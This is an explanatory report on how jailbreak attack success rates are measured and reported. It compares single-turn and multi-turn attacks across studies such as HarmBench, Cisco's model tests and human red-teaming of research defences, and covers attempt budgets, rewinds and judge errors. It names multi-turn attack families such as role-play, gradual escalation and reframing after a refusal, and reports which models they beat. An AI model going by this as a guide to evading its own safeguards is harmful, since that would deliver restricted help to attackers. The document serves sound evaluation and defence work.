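# How safety evaluations of language models should report single-turn and multi-turn attack results

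## Single-turn and multi-turn attacks, and the rate that measures them

Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, such as help with building a weapon or defrauding a stranger. Many also filter the model's inputs and outputs and monitor user accounts. A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets a model to give help that these safeguards are meant to prevent. Safety evaluations test jailbreaks under controlled conditions and commonly report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that succeed.

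Developers use these rates to decide whether to release a model, and some publish them in a system card, the document that reports a model's tests and safeguards. Buyers use them to choose between products, and regulators use them to judge whether a developer has tested enough. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, argue that a benchmark for any of these purposes must state which attacks and harms it covers and which it leaves out. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, described the safety benchmarks that developers report as "relatively narrow and idiosyncratic", and cited a count in which only 12 of 102 published safety benchmarks had been used to evaluate the leading models by March 2024.

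### A worked example

Suppose a tester writes 200 harmful requests and sends each one to a model as a single prompt in a new conversation. A judge (a person, a written rule or another model) labels six of the 200 replies as giving the requested help. The attack success rate is 6 ÷ 200, or 3%.

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a widely used test framework, put this into a formula. For one harmful behaviour *y*, an attack method produces *N* test prompts, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ. The target model *f* turns each prompt into a reply, and a classifier *c* marks the reply 1 if it shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not:

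ASR = (1/*N*) × Σ *c*(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*)

The model is represented here as a function that takes one prompt and returns one reply, so the formula cannot include a second message.

Suppose the tester may also send up to five more messages in each of the 194 conversations where the opening prompt failed, and the model ends up giving the help in 30 of them (an invented number, like the others). The total is then 36 successes in 200, or 18%. If an attempt means one try at one request from a fresh start to its end, both tests contain 200 attempts, and the model is the same in both. The 3% still correctly measures how often the opening prompt works, but a buyer whose users can send a second message needs the rate for whole conversations. The buyer can't work that out from the 3%, because it could have been 4% or 80%.

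In this example, the rate for conversations can't fall below the rate for opening prompts, because the tester keeps the first six successes. It can be lower when the single-turn and multi-turn tests use different prompts. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) ran both kinds of attack on fifteen closed models and found large gaps in both directions.

### Turns and adaptation

A single-turn attack consists of one prompt and one reply, while a multi-turn attack uses several prompts and replies in one conversation. Either kind can be static or adaptive. A static attack is fixed before the test begins, while an adaptive attack changes in response to the model's replies or to what the attacker knows about the defences.

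| | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| **Single-turn** | The tester sends each prompt from a stored list once and records the reply. | The attacker sends one prompt, reads the refusal, rewrites the prompt and sends the new version in a fresh conversation. |
| **Multi-turn** | The tester sends a script of five messages in order, whatever the model answers. | The attacker reads each reply and then decides what to write next in the same conversation. |

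Static tests are easy to repeat and give every model the same prompts. Once the prompts are public, however, developers can train on them and raise scores without making their models more resistant. Maple and colleagues keep their attack set private partly for this reason. A scripted conversation can also stop making sense if the model declines to give an answer that the next message assumes, and any refusals after that are weak evidence of resistance.

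People most easily misclassify attacks that rewrite a single prompt after each refusal. These attacks are single-turn because each conversation contains only one prompt, but the attacker learns from every failure. Each rewrite also starts a new attempt, so the result depends on the attempt budget, which is the number of attempts the tester allows on each request. All of HarmBench's attacks are single-turn, and some belong in this category because they search for a prompt by trying candidates against a model and keeping what works. A prompt developed against one model and sent unchanged to another is a static attack on the second model.

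Many writers use "multi-turn" to mean both that a conversation has several turns and that the attacker can adapt. Conley and Chang define it as interaction in which the attacker can adapt across turns, which leaves no term for a scripted conversation. This causes a problem only when someone compares rates. If a fixed list of single prompts gives 3% and a person in free conversation gets 18%, both the number of turns and the attacker's ability to react have changed, and you can't tell from the figures alone how much each contributed to the rise.

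### The bare model and the deployed product

A published rate also depends on which defences were in place during the test. Mazeika and colleagues distinguish model-level defences, such as refusal training, from system-level defences, which developers add around the model and which are mainly input and output filters. Their experiments focused on the model level. A finished product has both, along with a system prompt (standing instructions from the operator) and whatever account monitoring the provider runs. Monitoring can work across many conversations and days, so a test that sends each request from an account with no history will miss most of it.

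*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the product around a model can affect the attack success rate. One of the systems tested, CYGNET, had a mechanism that detected harmful content. On the public chat page, the mechanism ended the conversation as soon as it fired. Through the programming interface, which developers use to connect their own software, the user could continue. Human attackers succeeded on 169 of 240 requests (70.4%) before the mechanism fired, and on another 17 if they continued afterwards, for a total of 77.5%. The model was the same, so the seven-point difference comes from whether the product ends the conversation when the mechanism fires.

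Most of the evidence concerns models with few added safeguards. Conley and Chang state that they measured base models and that their results do not describe deployed products with system prompts and filters. Maple and colleagues expect "guardrailed" systems to resist attacks better than bare models, but this is an expectation for future results. Cisco, the networking and security company where Conley and Chang work, recommends runtime guardrails and monitoring outside the model. It sells a product of that kind, and the study did not test whether such measures lower the rate. A bare-model rate is therefore useful for comparing models but a poor estimate of what a customer will experience. It probably overstates the risk where good filters are in place, though nobody can tell by how much without testing the product itself.

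### How the single prompt became the convention

In early work on automated attacks, almost every team measured success in its own way. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine distinct evaluation set-ups. They also showed that the maximum length of the model's reply, a setting that had been neglected, could change the measured success rate by up to 30%. HarmBench standardised the procedure with 510 harmful behaviours, a common reply length and common classifiers, then compared 18 attack methods on 33 models. One prompt and one reply was a sensible unit at the time because it removed a source of variation when there were already too many.

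Other designers explained why they used single-turn attacks. The data and evaluation company Scale AI built *Adversarial Robustness*, a public ranking, on 1,000 human-written prompts. It used single-turn attacks "for the sake of evaluation simplicity", although its prompt writers also had experience with longer conversations. Scale AI retired the ranking in January 2025. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) introduced *AILuminate*, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that covers 12 categories of hazard. They chose single exchanges because these allow precise assessment of immediate safety concerns, and they left hazards that emerge through extended dialogue, among other matters, for future versions.

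Conley and Chang name HarmBench, AILuminate and TrustLLM as the widely used tests that are single-turn by design. All three are single-turn, but they measure different things. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2024) describes TrustLLM as covering six dimensions of trustworthiness, one of which is safety, with over 30 datasets and 16 models. AILuminate v1.0 uses hazardous requests that are not disguised by jailbreaks, and MLCommons describes it as a test "under normal conditions". Only HarmBench is designed to measure attack success in the strict sense.

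HarmBench has since become one of the five benchmarks in HELM Safety, a Stanford project that ran the same safety tests on 24 models, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) still presents it as a standardised framework. Researchers now also use its list of harmful behaviours outside its original procedure, in multi-turn tests. TrustLLM now serves mainly as a point of reference. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) assesses language models on a closely similar set of six dimensions, while *TrustLDM* (2026) calls TrustLLM the most extensive evaluation of its kind to date but criticises it and its peers for relying on static samples that can leak into training data.

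AILuminate has changed most. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that the makers of AILuminate's 2024 predecessor had already listed ways their benchmark could give people a false sense of safety. MLCommons later added a separate jailbreak benchmark, which gives a model each request twice, once plainly and once inside a known type of attack. In one set of results, MLCommons reported that none of 39 models scored as well under attack as on its ordinary safety rating. Version 1.0, of October 2026, used this method to test eight open-weight systems (those whose models anyone can download) with 264 requests. Maple and colleagues found unsafe replies in 11.08% of cases at baseline and 18.65% under attack, a difference of 7.57 percentage points (pp). Three of the five larger systems gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than at baseline, possibly because they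 reacted to a jailbreak's form rather than its content.

Even this newest version tests only one prompt and one reply, and excludes multi-turn attacks. Multi-turn test sets exist, but *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a new and larger collection, describes the earlier ones as small or heavily dependent on templates.

### The human attackers of 2024

The study by Li and colleagues, most of whom worked at Scale AI, was an early warning that the convention could mislead. Several research groups had published new defences against which automated single-turn attacks had success rates near zero. Li and colleagues tested four of them, all built on the small open model Llama 3 8B, by having experienced human attackers try 240 HarmBench requests through an ordinary chat window. Each person had 30 minutes per request and could take any number of turns in that time. If the first person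 succeeded only in part, another started afresh, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected the result. A success counted only when a human reviewer and a classifier model both accepted it.

For comparison, the team ran six automated single-turn attacks on three of the defences and counted a defence as having failed on a request if any of the six succeeded. For CYGNET, which was closed, they cited its developers' figures.

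| Defence | Human attackers, multi-turn | Six automated attacks combined, single-turn |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% (cited, not rerun) |

The paper's headline is a success rate of over 70% against defences that report single-digit rates under automated single-turn attacks. The table supports this with two qualifications. Human attackers passed 70% on only three of the four defences, and one of those three, DERTA, had already failed on most requests under the automated attacks in this test. Among the three defences on which the team ran the automated attacks itself, the contrast between automated and human attacks is sharpest for LAT, where no single automated method succeeded more than 5.8% of the time and people succeeded three times in four. A buyer comparing single-turn rates would also have chosen CYGNET over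 RR, although human attackers broke CYGNET more often.

It is less clear how much of this was due to the extra turns. Of the successful HarmBench conversations, 91.62% took more than one turn, but this does not show that the attackers would have failed with only one. The attackers were also skilled humans who could adapt as they went, and sometimes a colleague made a fresh attempt. The automated attacks differed on nearly all of these points, and Li and colleagues warn against comparing the two columns one-to-one. They also added no filters or guard models, so the figures describe research defences on a 2024 model, not a commercial product.

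The team published 537 of the successful conversations, which contain 2,912 prompts, an average of a little over five each. The collection contains no failures, so nobody can compute a success rate from it. It can serve as a test set, but replaying the stored prompts against a new model is a static test, even though the original attackers adapted at every turn. Li and colleagues left for future work an experiment that limits human attackers to one message, which would isolate the effect of multiple turns.

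## Fifteen models tested both ways

Li and colleagues tested research defences built on one small open model. Conley and Chang extended the comparison to commercial models in *Proprietary Problems*, which Cisco published in May 2026. They ran single-turn and multi-turn attacks on four models from OpenAI, five from Anthropic, three from Amazon and one from Google. They also tested xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with and without reasoning mode, in which a model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Cisco counts the two Grok configurations as separate models, which brings its total to fifteen.

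Each model received the same 2,006 single-turn prompts, for a total of 30,090. For the multi-turn tests, the team ran 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, or roughly 466 attacks and 97 conversations per model. The attacker could change approach from one turn to the next.

Cisco's multi-turn rate is the share of individual attacks that succeeded, and an average conversation contained 4.8 attacks. Conley and Chang don't explain how the attacks within a conversation relate to each other, so readers can't convert the published rates into rates per conversation.

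### The rates and the ranking

The table shows ten of the fifteen models, starting with the most resistant to single prompts. Most figures come from Conley and Chang. The single-turn rate for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from SC Media, a security news site, and the one for Nova 2 Lite comes from Cisco's summary of the study. Nova Lite's single-turn rate is calculated from its multi-turn rate and the gap between the two.

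| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 pp |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 pp |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.20% | +12.6 pp |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 pp |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 pp |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 pp |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 pp |
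| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 pp |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 pp |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 pp |

Nova 2 Lite moves furthest in the ranking, from the twelfth-lowest single-turn rate to the lowest multi-turn rate. Gemini 3 Pro drops from tenth to fourteenth. GPT-5.4's single-turn rate lies within the range for Anthropic's five models (2.19% to 3.64%), so a buyer looking only at single-turn results would see little difference between them. But all five Anthropic models had lower multi-turn rates than GPT-5.4, between 11.16% and 16.20%. OpenAI's two smaller models, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano, had about half GPT-5.4's multi-turn rate.

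Ratios and percentage-point differences can rank the same gaps differently. Cisco describes GPT-5.4's rise as ninefold and Gemini 3 Pro's as fourfold, but Gemini's rise is two and a half times as large in percentage points. A small rise produces a large ratio when the starting rate is near zero, so readers need both the single-turn and multi-turn rates.

Averaging the two rates hides the gap between them. Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley, who introduced Cisco's public ranking of models, describe a combined score that weights single-turn and multi-turn resistance equally. Using the study's figures, GPT-5.4 would score about 86%, which is "Excellent" on Cisco's scale, even though almost a quarter of the multi-turn attacks succeeded.

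### Cisco's earlier study of open-weight models

Six months earlier, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) had made a similar comparison of eight open-weight models in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*. They sent each model 1,024 single prompts drawn at random from a proprietary database. For the conversations, they set 96 harmful goals and pursued each with five strategies. An older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote the attacks and scored the replies. The average success rate was 13.11% for single prompts and 64.21% for conversations, and all eight models had a higher rate in conversations.

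Cisco summarises this as an increase of two to ten times, but the rates in the study's table rise by a factor of between 1.7 (Google's Gemma 3 1B, 15.33% to 25.86%) and 8.5 (Microsoft's Phi-4, 6.35% to 54.20%). The size of the multi-turn sample is also unclear. Trying 96 goals in five ways on eight models takes 3,840 attacks, but Chang and colleagues report only 499 conversations across all models, which is too few even if each contained five attacks.

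The team suggested that the gaps reflect developers' priorities, with narrower gaps at companies that emphasise safety, and Cisco repeated this for closed models. Google's results don't fit this explanation well, because its Gemma 3 1B had the narrowest gap in the first study and its Gemini 3 Pro had the widest in the second. Gemma 3 1B was also by far the smallest of the eight models. A model that small may fail to produce useful help even when it doesn't refuse, which would lower the attack success rate against it for reasons unrelated to safety training. Chang and colleagues left comparing different sizes within one model family for later work.

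### Differences between families of attack

Both studies sorted multi-turn attacks into the same five families: role-play, deliberate ambiguity, reframing after a refusal, splitting a request into parts, and gradual escalation. Across the closed models, the average success rate ranged only from 20.04% for gradual escalation to 29.89% for role-play. Success rates differed much more between models, with a gap of 79.51 to 89.25 percentage points between the most and least exposed models for each attack family.

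Conley and Chang take these spreads as evidence that one overall multi-turn rate can hide a model's weakness to a particular family, but the spreads don't show that. Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning and Nova 2 Lite are 80.41 points apart on the overall rate, so the spread within each family would be 80.41 points even if each model had the same rate in all five families. A reader has to compare one model's rates across the families to find a hidden weakness.

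In the open-weight study, the gap between the success rates of the best and worst attack families against a given model ranged from 4 points for Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air to 15 points for DeepSeek v3.1. Within a single family, the gap between the most and least vulnerable models was 57 to 73 points. The choice of model therefore mattered far more than the choice of attack family, although 15 points is enough to justify reporting results by family. Role-play had the highest average success rate in the study of closed models but the lowest in the open-weight study, so a tester can't pick the strongest family in advance and skip the others.

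### Why the gap does not measure the effect of extra turns

Gemini 3 Pro's figure in the table is 18.10% for single-turn attacks and 73.35% for multi-turn attacks, but the study's design doesn't establish that the extra turns caused the difference. Conley and Chang call their analysis "comparative rather than causal" in the methods section, although the phrase "collapse under iterative pressure" in the Cisco study's subtitle suggests a causal reading.

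Every model faced the same prompts within each half of the study, so it is fair to compare models on single-turn attacks, or on multi-turn attacks. But the two halves used different material. The team classified the single prompts by content types such as hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, while the categories for multi-turn attacks included murder, bomb threats and attempts to extract hidden instructions. Conley and Chang describe no step for matching requests between the two halves.

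The Nova results show why this matters. The attack success rate against Nova Lite was 34.74 points lower in conversation than in single-turn tests. If the conversations had started from the same prompts and been scored the same way, extra turns could only have added successes. Some other difference, perhaps harder requests, weaker openings or stricter scoring, must have outweighed any benefit from the extra turns. The same difference was present in the Gemini 3 Pro tests, and it may have made Gemini's gap larger or smaller than the true effect of extra turns. Subtracting Nova's figure would not correct for it, because models vary in which requests they refuse.

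The two kinds of test can also differ in the number of tries and the scoring. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark designed to separate the parts of a multi-turn attack, notes that success also depends on when the attacker retries, how many strategies the tester samples and who evaluates the result. A higher success rate may therefore only mean that the tester tried more attacks.

*DistressBench* (2026), from a neighbouring field, handles the same problem more cautiously. It measures how well models support people in a crisis, and models scored 0.742 on its single-turn tasks and 0.685 on its multi-turn tasks. The paper does not attribute the gap to the length of the conversations, because the multi-turn tasks might be harder and marked more strictly. It also withdraws an attempt to track decline turn by turn, after finding that clinicians' labels for individual turns agreed barely more often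 than chance.

*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) tested each attack both as a single prompt and as a conversation with the same content. The single prompts succeeded 21.0% of the time and the conversations 24.1%, but which format worked better depended on the model. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only as conversations and 8.3% only as single prompts. With GPT-3.5, every attack that worked as a conversation also worked as a single prompt, and in a third of cases only the single prompt worked. These models are now old, but the experiment shows that splitting up the same text can help or hinder an attacker.

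*DailySafe* (2026), which tests whether models notice risks in everyday conversations that include images, found similarly mixed results for more recent models. When it merged all of a user's messages into one request, the safety score rose for seven of the 16 models and fell for nine. The average change was −1.21 points, and individual changes ranged from −9.40 to +6.50. No attacker was adapting to the replies, so the test can't show what a determined person gains from extra turns, but it suggests that the arrangement of the messages alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 55 points.

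Song and colleagues found a larger advantage for conversations. They generated single-turn attacks for the harmful goals in their multi-turn collection, and the advantage of conversations grew with the number of turns. In one category, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8%. This is better evidence than Cisco's gap because both kinds of attack had the same goals. But it probably still overstates the effect. The team grouped its conversations by how many turns each had needed to succeed, which suggests that it kept only the successful ones. The 44.8% also comes from one of five categories chosen because single prompts did worst there.

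To isolate the effect of turns, a tester would run two tests with the same attacker, requests, total number of messages and judge. In one test, the attacker would start a new conversation with every message, and in the other, it would continue the same conversation. Cisco's study wasn't designed this way, so the gaps between its single-turn and multi-turn results combine the effect of turns with everything else that changed between the two tests.

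### Other limits of the study

Conley and Chang tested bare models, but those tested through a cloud service may not have been entirely bare. Sambamoorthy and colleagues note that some providers may apply filters that customers can't switch off, so a result in Cisco's ranking may partly reflect the provider's filters. They don't identify the models affected. Chang told Help Net Security, in *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, that guardrails "attenuate risk but do not eliminate it". That is plausible, but the study didn't measure the effect of guardrails.

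The team also chose its prompts for both broad coverage and difficulty. It included prompts that already had high success rates and made some on violence and self-harm deliberately challenging. A rate of 73.35% therefore doesn't estimate how often misuse would succeed in ordinary traffic. Conley and Chang don't say which models the prompts had previously worked on. If those models included older versions of Nova, the selection alone could have raised Nova's single-turn rates, which might explain part of the negative gaps.

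The study used the success labels that came with the existing data and did not judge the replies again. The paper does not report how often two judges agreed, and it leaves the description of the mix of human and automated review to Cisco's separate methodology. If the judges were more lenient in one half of the study than in the other, part of the gap between the rates would come from the scoring.

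The results for individual kinds of harm are based on even less data. Most categories in the multi-turn half contain about five attacks per model, so one more success raises a model's rate in that category by about 20 percentage points. Pooling all fifteen models gives more stable figures, such as 61.33% for murder (75 attacks) and 3.70% for bomb threats (54 attacks). Conley and Chang recommend using even these pooled figures only to decide what to test next. The overall multi-turn rates are based on far more data, but attacks within one conversation may be related, in which case they provide less information than the same number of independent attacks.

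Cisco has a commercial interest in the conclusion because it sells AI Defense, a security product for companies that use AI models. It ran the open-weight study on part of that product, and the study recommends the kind of protection Cisco sells. The closed-model study ends by calling for fuller reporting, while Cisco's summary of it calls for guardrails. A commercial interest doesn't make the measurements wrong, but outsiders can't exactly repeat the single-turn half of the open-weight study because the prompt database is proprietary.

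### How far the single-turn rate predicts the multi-turn rate

These objections don't undermine the study's main negative finding, that the single-turn rate did not predict the multi-turn rate in this group of models. Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning had almost the same single-turn rate, 34.05% and 34.15%, but their multi-turn rates were 7.89% and 88.30%. Both models faced the same single-turn test and the same multi-turn test, so this comparison doesn't depend on the gap between the two halves of the study. A buyer who saw only the single-turn results would have had no reason to expect such different multi-turn rates.

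The models' single-turn rates partly predicted their order by multi-turn rate. A rank correlation is 1 when two tests put models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. For the ten entries in the table, it is about 0.47. Without the three Nova models it rises to about 0.86, so much of the disagreement comes from one developer's products. Every model with a single-turn rate below 5% had a multi-turn rate below 25%, but the multi-turn rates within that group ranged from 11.16% to 24.68%.

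*Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), which tests how models respond to teenagers, found a stronger relationship. The rank correlation between single-turn and multi-turn scores was 0.732, although one model rose from sixth place to first and another fell from third to eighth. Single-turn scores didn't predict multi-turn scores in Cisco's group, but this result, from different models and risks, shows that they sometimes can. A buyer still can't know beforehand whether a particular model will keep its rank.

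Nova 2 Lite also shows why reporting only one of the two rates can mislead. It has the lowest multi-turn attack success rate of the fifteen models, but about a third of the single-turn prompts succeeded against it, and a real attacker could use those. For a model like this, the higher of the two rates better indicates its exposure.

Developers have since released newer versions of many of these models. By July 2026, the tests in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* covered Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Cisco's rates don't apply to these successors, which need their own single-turn and multi-turn tests.

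## Fixing what counts as one attempt

A multi-turn test can produce a higher success rate than a single-turn test only because the attacker had more tries. To prevent this, a tester has to decide before sending the first message what unit to count, how long a conversation may run, how often the attacker may start again, whether the attacker may take back a refused message, and when to stop.

### Messages, conversations and requests

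Suppose a tester has 100 harmful requests, holds three conversations about each one and sends five messages in every conversation. That makes 300 conversations and 1,500 messages. If the model gives harmful help in 30 replies, spread across 24 conversations about 15 different requests, the attack success rate is 2% per message, 8% per conversation or 15% per request.

All three rates are correct, but they have different uses. Someone who runs an output filter needs the rate per message, because the filter checks replies one at a time. The rate per conversation is the chance that one try succeeds, and the rate per request is the share of harmful goals that an attacker with three tries can reach. The conversation is the right unit for comparison with a single-turn test, because a single prompt and a whole conversation are each one try at one request from a fresh start.

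Some published definitions count replies instead of attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives a common form of the attack success rate, in which a request counts as broken if the judge rates any of up to K replies as a success. The rate is a fraction of requests, but K is a number of replies. A five-message conversation therefore uses five of the K replies, while a tester who counts attempts would record one.

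### Turns, restarts and rewinds

The turn limit is the number of messages the attacker may send in one conversation. If the tester counts a success at any turn, a higher limit can only add successes, so rates from a five-turn test and a fifty-turn test aren't directly comparable. Equal numbers of turns also don't guarantee equal effort. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* notes that two attacks can draw the same number of replies but use very different amounts of resources, because one may use additional models or heavy computation to prepare its prompts.

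A restart begins a new attempt because it opens a new conversation about the same request, without the earlier refusals in the model's context. An attacker with three restarts therefore has an attempt budget of four. The tester also has to state whether the attacker carries anything over between conversations, because an attacker who has studied nine refusals may do much better on the tenth try, whereas the chance of success stays the same on every try if nothing carries over.

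In a rewind, the attacker deletes a refused message and the model's refusal, then sends a different message. The model then has no record of the refusal. Some chat products allow this by letting users edit an earlier message. People who connect their own software to a model can often do it too, because their software supplies the conversation history.

A rewind gives the attacker another chance but doesn't begin a new attempt, because the conversation hasn't restarted. A ten-turn conversation with up to three retries at each turn can take 40 messages from the attacker, although the final transcript shows only ten. A tester who allows rewinds should count every message the model received, including the deleted ones.

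### When to stop

Testers can save money by stopping attempts on a request after the first success. The request already counts as broken, so stopping early doesn't change the share of requests broken within the full attempt budget. But testers then can't tell whether attacks on that request would succeed once in ten tries or nine times in ten.

Stopping early also makes the judge part of the attack. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* points out that stopping on a judge's verdict can change which replies the model generates. If the judge wrongly accepts a harmless reply on turn two, the conversation ends and the tester records a success, even if the model would have refused on every later turn.

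A rule that makes the attacker give up after a set number of refusals will make the model look more resistant than it would be to a patient person. If the limit is two, the test will miss every attack that would have succeeded after the second refusal.

### Why ASR@1 does not determine ASR@k

ASR@k is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If attempts on a request are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* gives the example of a 1% chance, which grows to about 60% over 90 attempts although no single attempt becomes more effective.

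But requests differ in difficulty, and how they differ determines how fast the rate grows. The table shows three invented models, all with an ASR@1 of 2%.

| Attempts per request | Model A: every request breaks 2% of the time | Model B: a tenth of requests break 20% of the time, the rest never | Model C: 2% of requests always break, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 6.7% | 2% |
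| 10 | 18.3% | 8.9% | 2% |
| 50 | 63.6% | 10.0% | 2% |

With ten attempts per request, model A's attack success rate is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18.3%. Only a tenth of requests are vulnerable for model B, so its rate is 0.1 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or 8.9%. Model C stays at 2% because its vulnerable requests break on the first try and the others never do. Model C's developer could look for a handful of weak spots and fix them. That wouldn't work for model A, because an attacker who keeps trying will eventually get help with almost any request.

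Models A and C are the two extremes. If attempts are independent and each request has its own fixed chance of succeeding, a model with an ASR@1 of 2% can have an ASR@10 anywhere from 2% to 18.3%. An attacker who learns from failures could exceed 18.3%. Testers therefore cannot calculate ASR@k from ASR@1 and have to measure it.

This also happens with real models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) reports an experiment with 100 harmful prompts at different temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's replies are). The average success rate for one try stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the spread of success rates across individual prompts changed greatly. Two settings can therefore have nearly the same ASR@1 but different ASR@10. The paper also notes that if one success is enough, anyone can raise an attack's success rate by repeating it against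 a model whose replies vary.

### Estimating ASR@k

The simplest way to measure ASR@10 is to make ten attempts on each request and count the requests that broke. A tester who makes more than ten attempts can get a steadier estimate from the same data. For a request with *n* attempts and *c* successes, the estimate is:

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts that all failed. Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance that *k* randomly chosen attempts include no success, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance of at least one success.

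Suppose a request succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts, and the tester wants to estimate the chance of at least one success in ten. A random selection of ten of the 20 attempts misses both successes with probability 10/20 × 9/19, or 23.7%, so the estimate is 76.3%. Putting the observed rate of 10% into 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ instead gives 65.1%, and this method's estimates are too low on average.

The tester does the calculation separately for each request and then averages the results. Pooling all the attempts first would make models A, B and C look identical again, because 2% of each model's attempts succeed.

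The formula needs at least *k* attempts on every request, and the tester must make all the planned attempts even after one succeeds. A tester who stops at the first success can still report the share of requests broken by attempt *k*, although that figure will be noisier. Reporting this share also suits an attacker who learns between attempts, because the formula ignores the order of attempts and would mix the attacker's weak early ones with the stronger later ones.

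The attempts also have to differ from one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a test in which a hundred stored replies per request came from one fixed prompt at temperature 0, so they were in effect one attempt copied a hundred times. The formula can still be applied to such data, but the result isn't the success rate of an attacker with a hundred tries.

Other measures have similar names. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as a success only if all *k* attempts succeed. This rate measures how reliably an attack works, and it falls as *k* grows. A reader who mistook it for ASR@k would conclude that making more attempts lowers an attacker's chance of success.

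*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) covers attacks with adjustable settings, such as conversation length. The success rate for one setting can be well below the share of requests that succeed under at least one of several settings, which the paper calls union coverage. It proposes reporting union coverage along with the best, average and per-setting rates. But trying ten settings once each takes ten attempts, so the fair comparison is with ten attempts at the best single setting. Otherwise a tester could mistake the benefit of extra attempts for a benefit of varying the settings.

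### Scoring the last reply or any reply

A conversation contains several replies, so the tester has to decide which can count as a success. *SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports one success rate based on the last reply alone and another that counts success at any of the first ten turns.

The argument for counting a success on any turn is that a later refusal can't take back help the attacker already has. Kasu, Lukas and Poppi, in *When the Chain of Thought Knows Better*, collected 450 conversations with three small reasoning models and labelled 15 turns in each. They found that a model could adopt an unsafe position early and defend it for the rest of the conversation, while its refusal rate on the last turn looked no different from a resistant model's. The study shows that a tester who reads only the last reply can miss a success, but it used one scenario and one attacking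 model, so it can't show how often this happens elsewhere.

The argument for judging only the last turn is that it treats single-turn and multi-turn tests equally. In a single-turn attempt, the judge assesses one reply. If any of ten replies can count, the judge has ten chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly counts 2% of harmless replies as successes would, if its mistakes were independent, record a false success in 18.3% of ten-turn conversations with a model that never gave harmful help. Early replies also often give background that prepares for the real request, and a lenient judge may count them as successes.

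Counting a success at any turn measures exposure better than judging only the last reply, because an attacker can use help from any point in the conversation. But testers who count any turn need to know how often their judge wrongly marks harmless replies as successes, because these errors make longer conversations look more dangerous than they are. If the conversation ends at the first success, the two rules give the same result, since the successful reply is also the last one. If it continues, testers who save every reply can publish both rates with some extra judging.

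An attacker may also assemble harmful help from several replies, none of which would count as a success on its own. Both rules miss such an attack if the judge sees only one reply at a time. The framework in *MT-JailBench* allows for a judge that reads the whole conversation.

### Cisco's attacks and conversations

Cisco reports its multi-turn results for closed models as shares of attacks and gives no rate per conversation. It isn't clear what counts as one attack. Conley and Chang describe it as an interactive attempt in which the attacker can adapt across turns, which sounds like a whole conversation. But conversations contain 4.8 attacks on average, so an attack must usually be smaller than a conversation. The study applies its success labels to what it calls "attacker-response records", so an attack may be a single exchange, although Conley and Chang don't confirm this.

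Counting successes per conversation instead of per attack could change the results substantially. Suppose every conversation contained five attacks. Nova 2 Lite's success rate of 7.89% per attack would then mean that 7.9% of conversations succeeded if the attacks in each conversation either all succeeded or all failed, and 39.5% if no conversation contained more than one success. For Claude Opus 4.5, with a rate of 11.16% per attack, the range would be 11.2% to 55.8%.

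These ranges overlap, so the model with the lowest rate per attack may not have the lowest rate per conversation. Some differences are too large for the ranking to change. Under the same assumption, Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning would have a rate of at least 88.3% per conversation, far above the highest possible rate for either of the other two.

### Whether conversations add more than extra tries

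Multi-turn attacks may succeed more often than single-turn attacks mostly because they include more tries. Ten messages in one conversation give an attacker ten tries, as do ten separate prompts. If extra tries explain the whole advantage, ASR@10 for single prompts should match the success rate of one ten-message conversation.

Some evidence supports the sceptic. *One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that single-prompt versions of successful human conversations beat the originals by up to 17.5 percentage points. However, its combined score compares the best of three single-prompt versions with one conversation, and the extra tries could account for part of such an advantage. Even so, the content of a successful conversation evidently often still works when the model receives it all at once.

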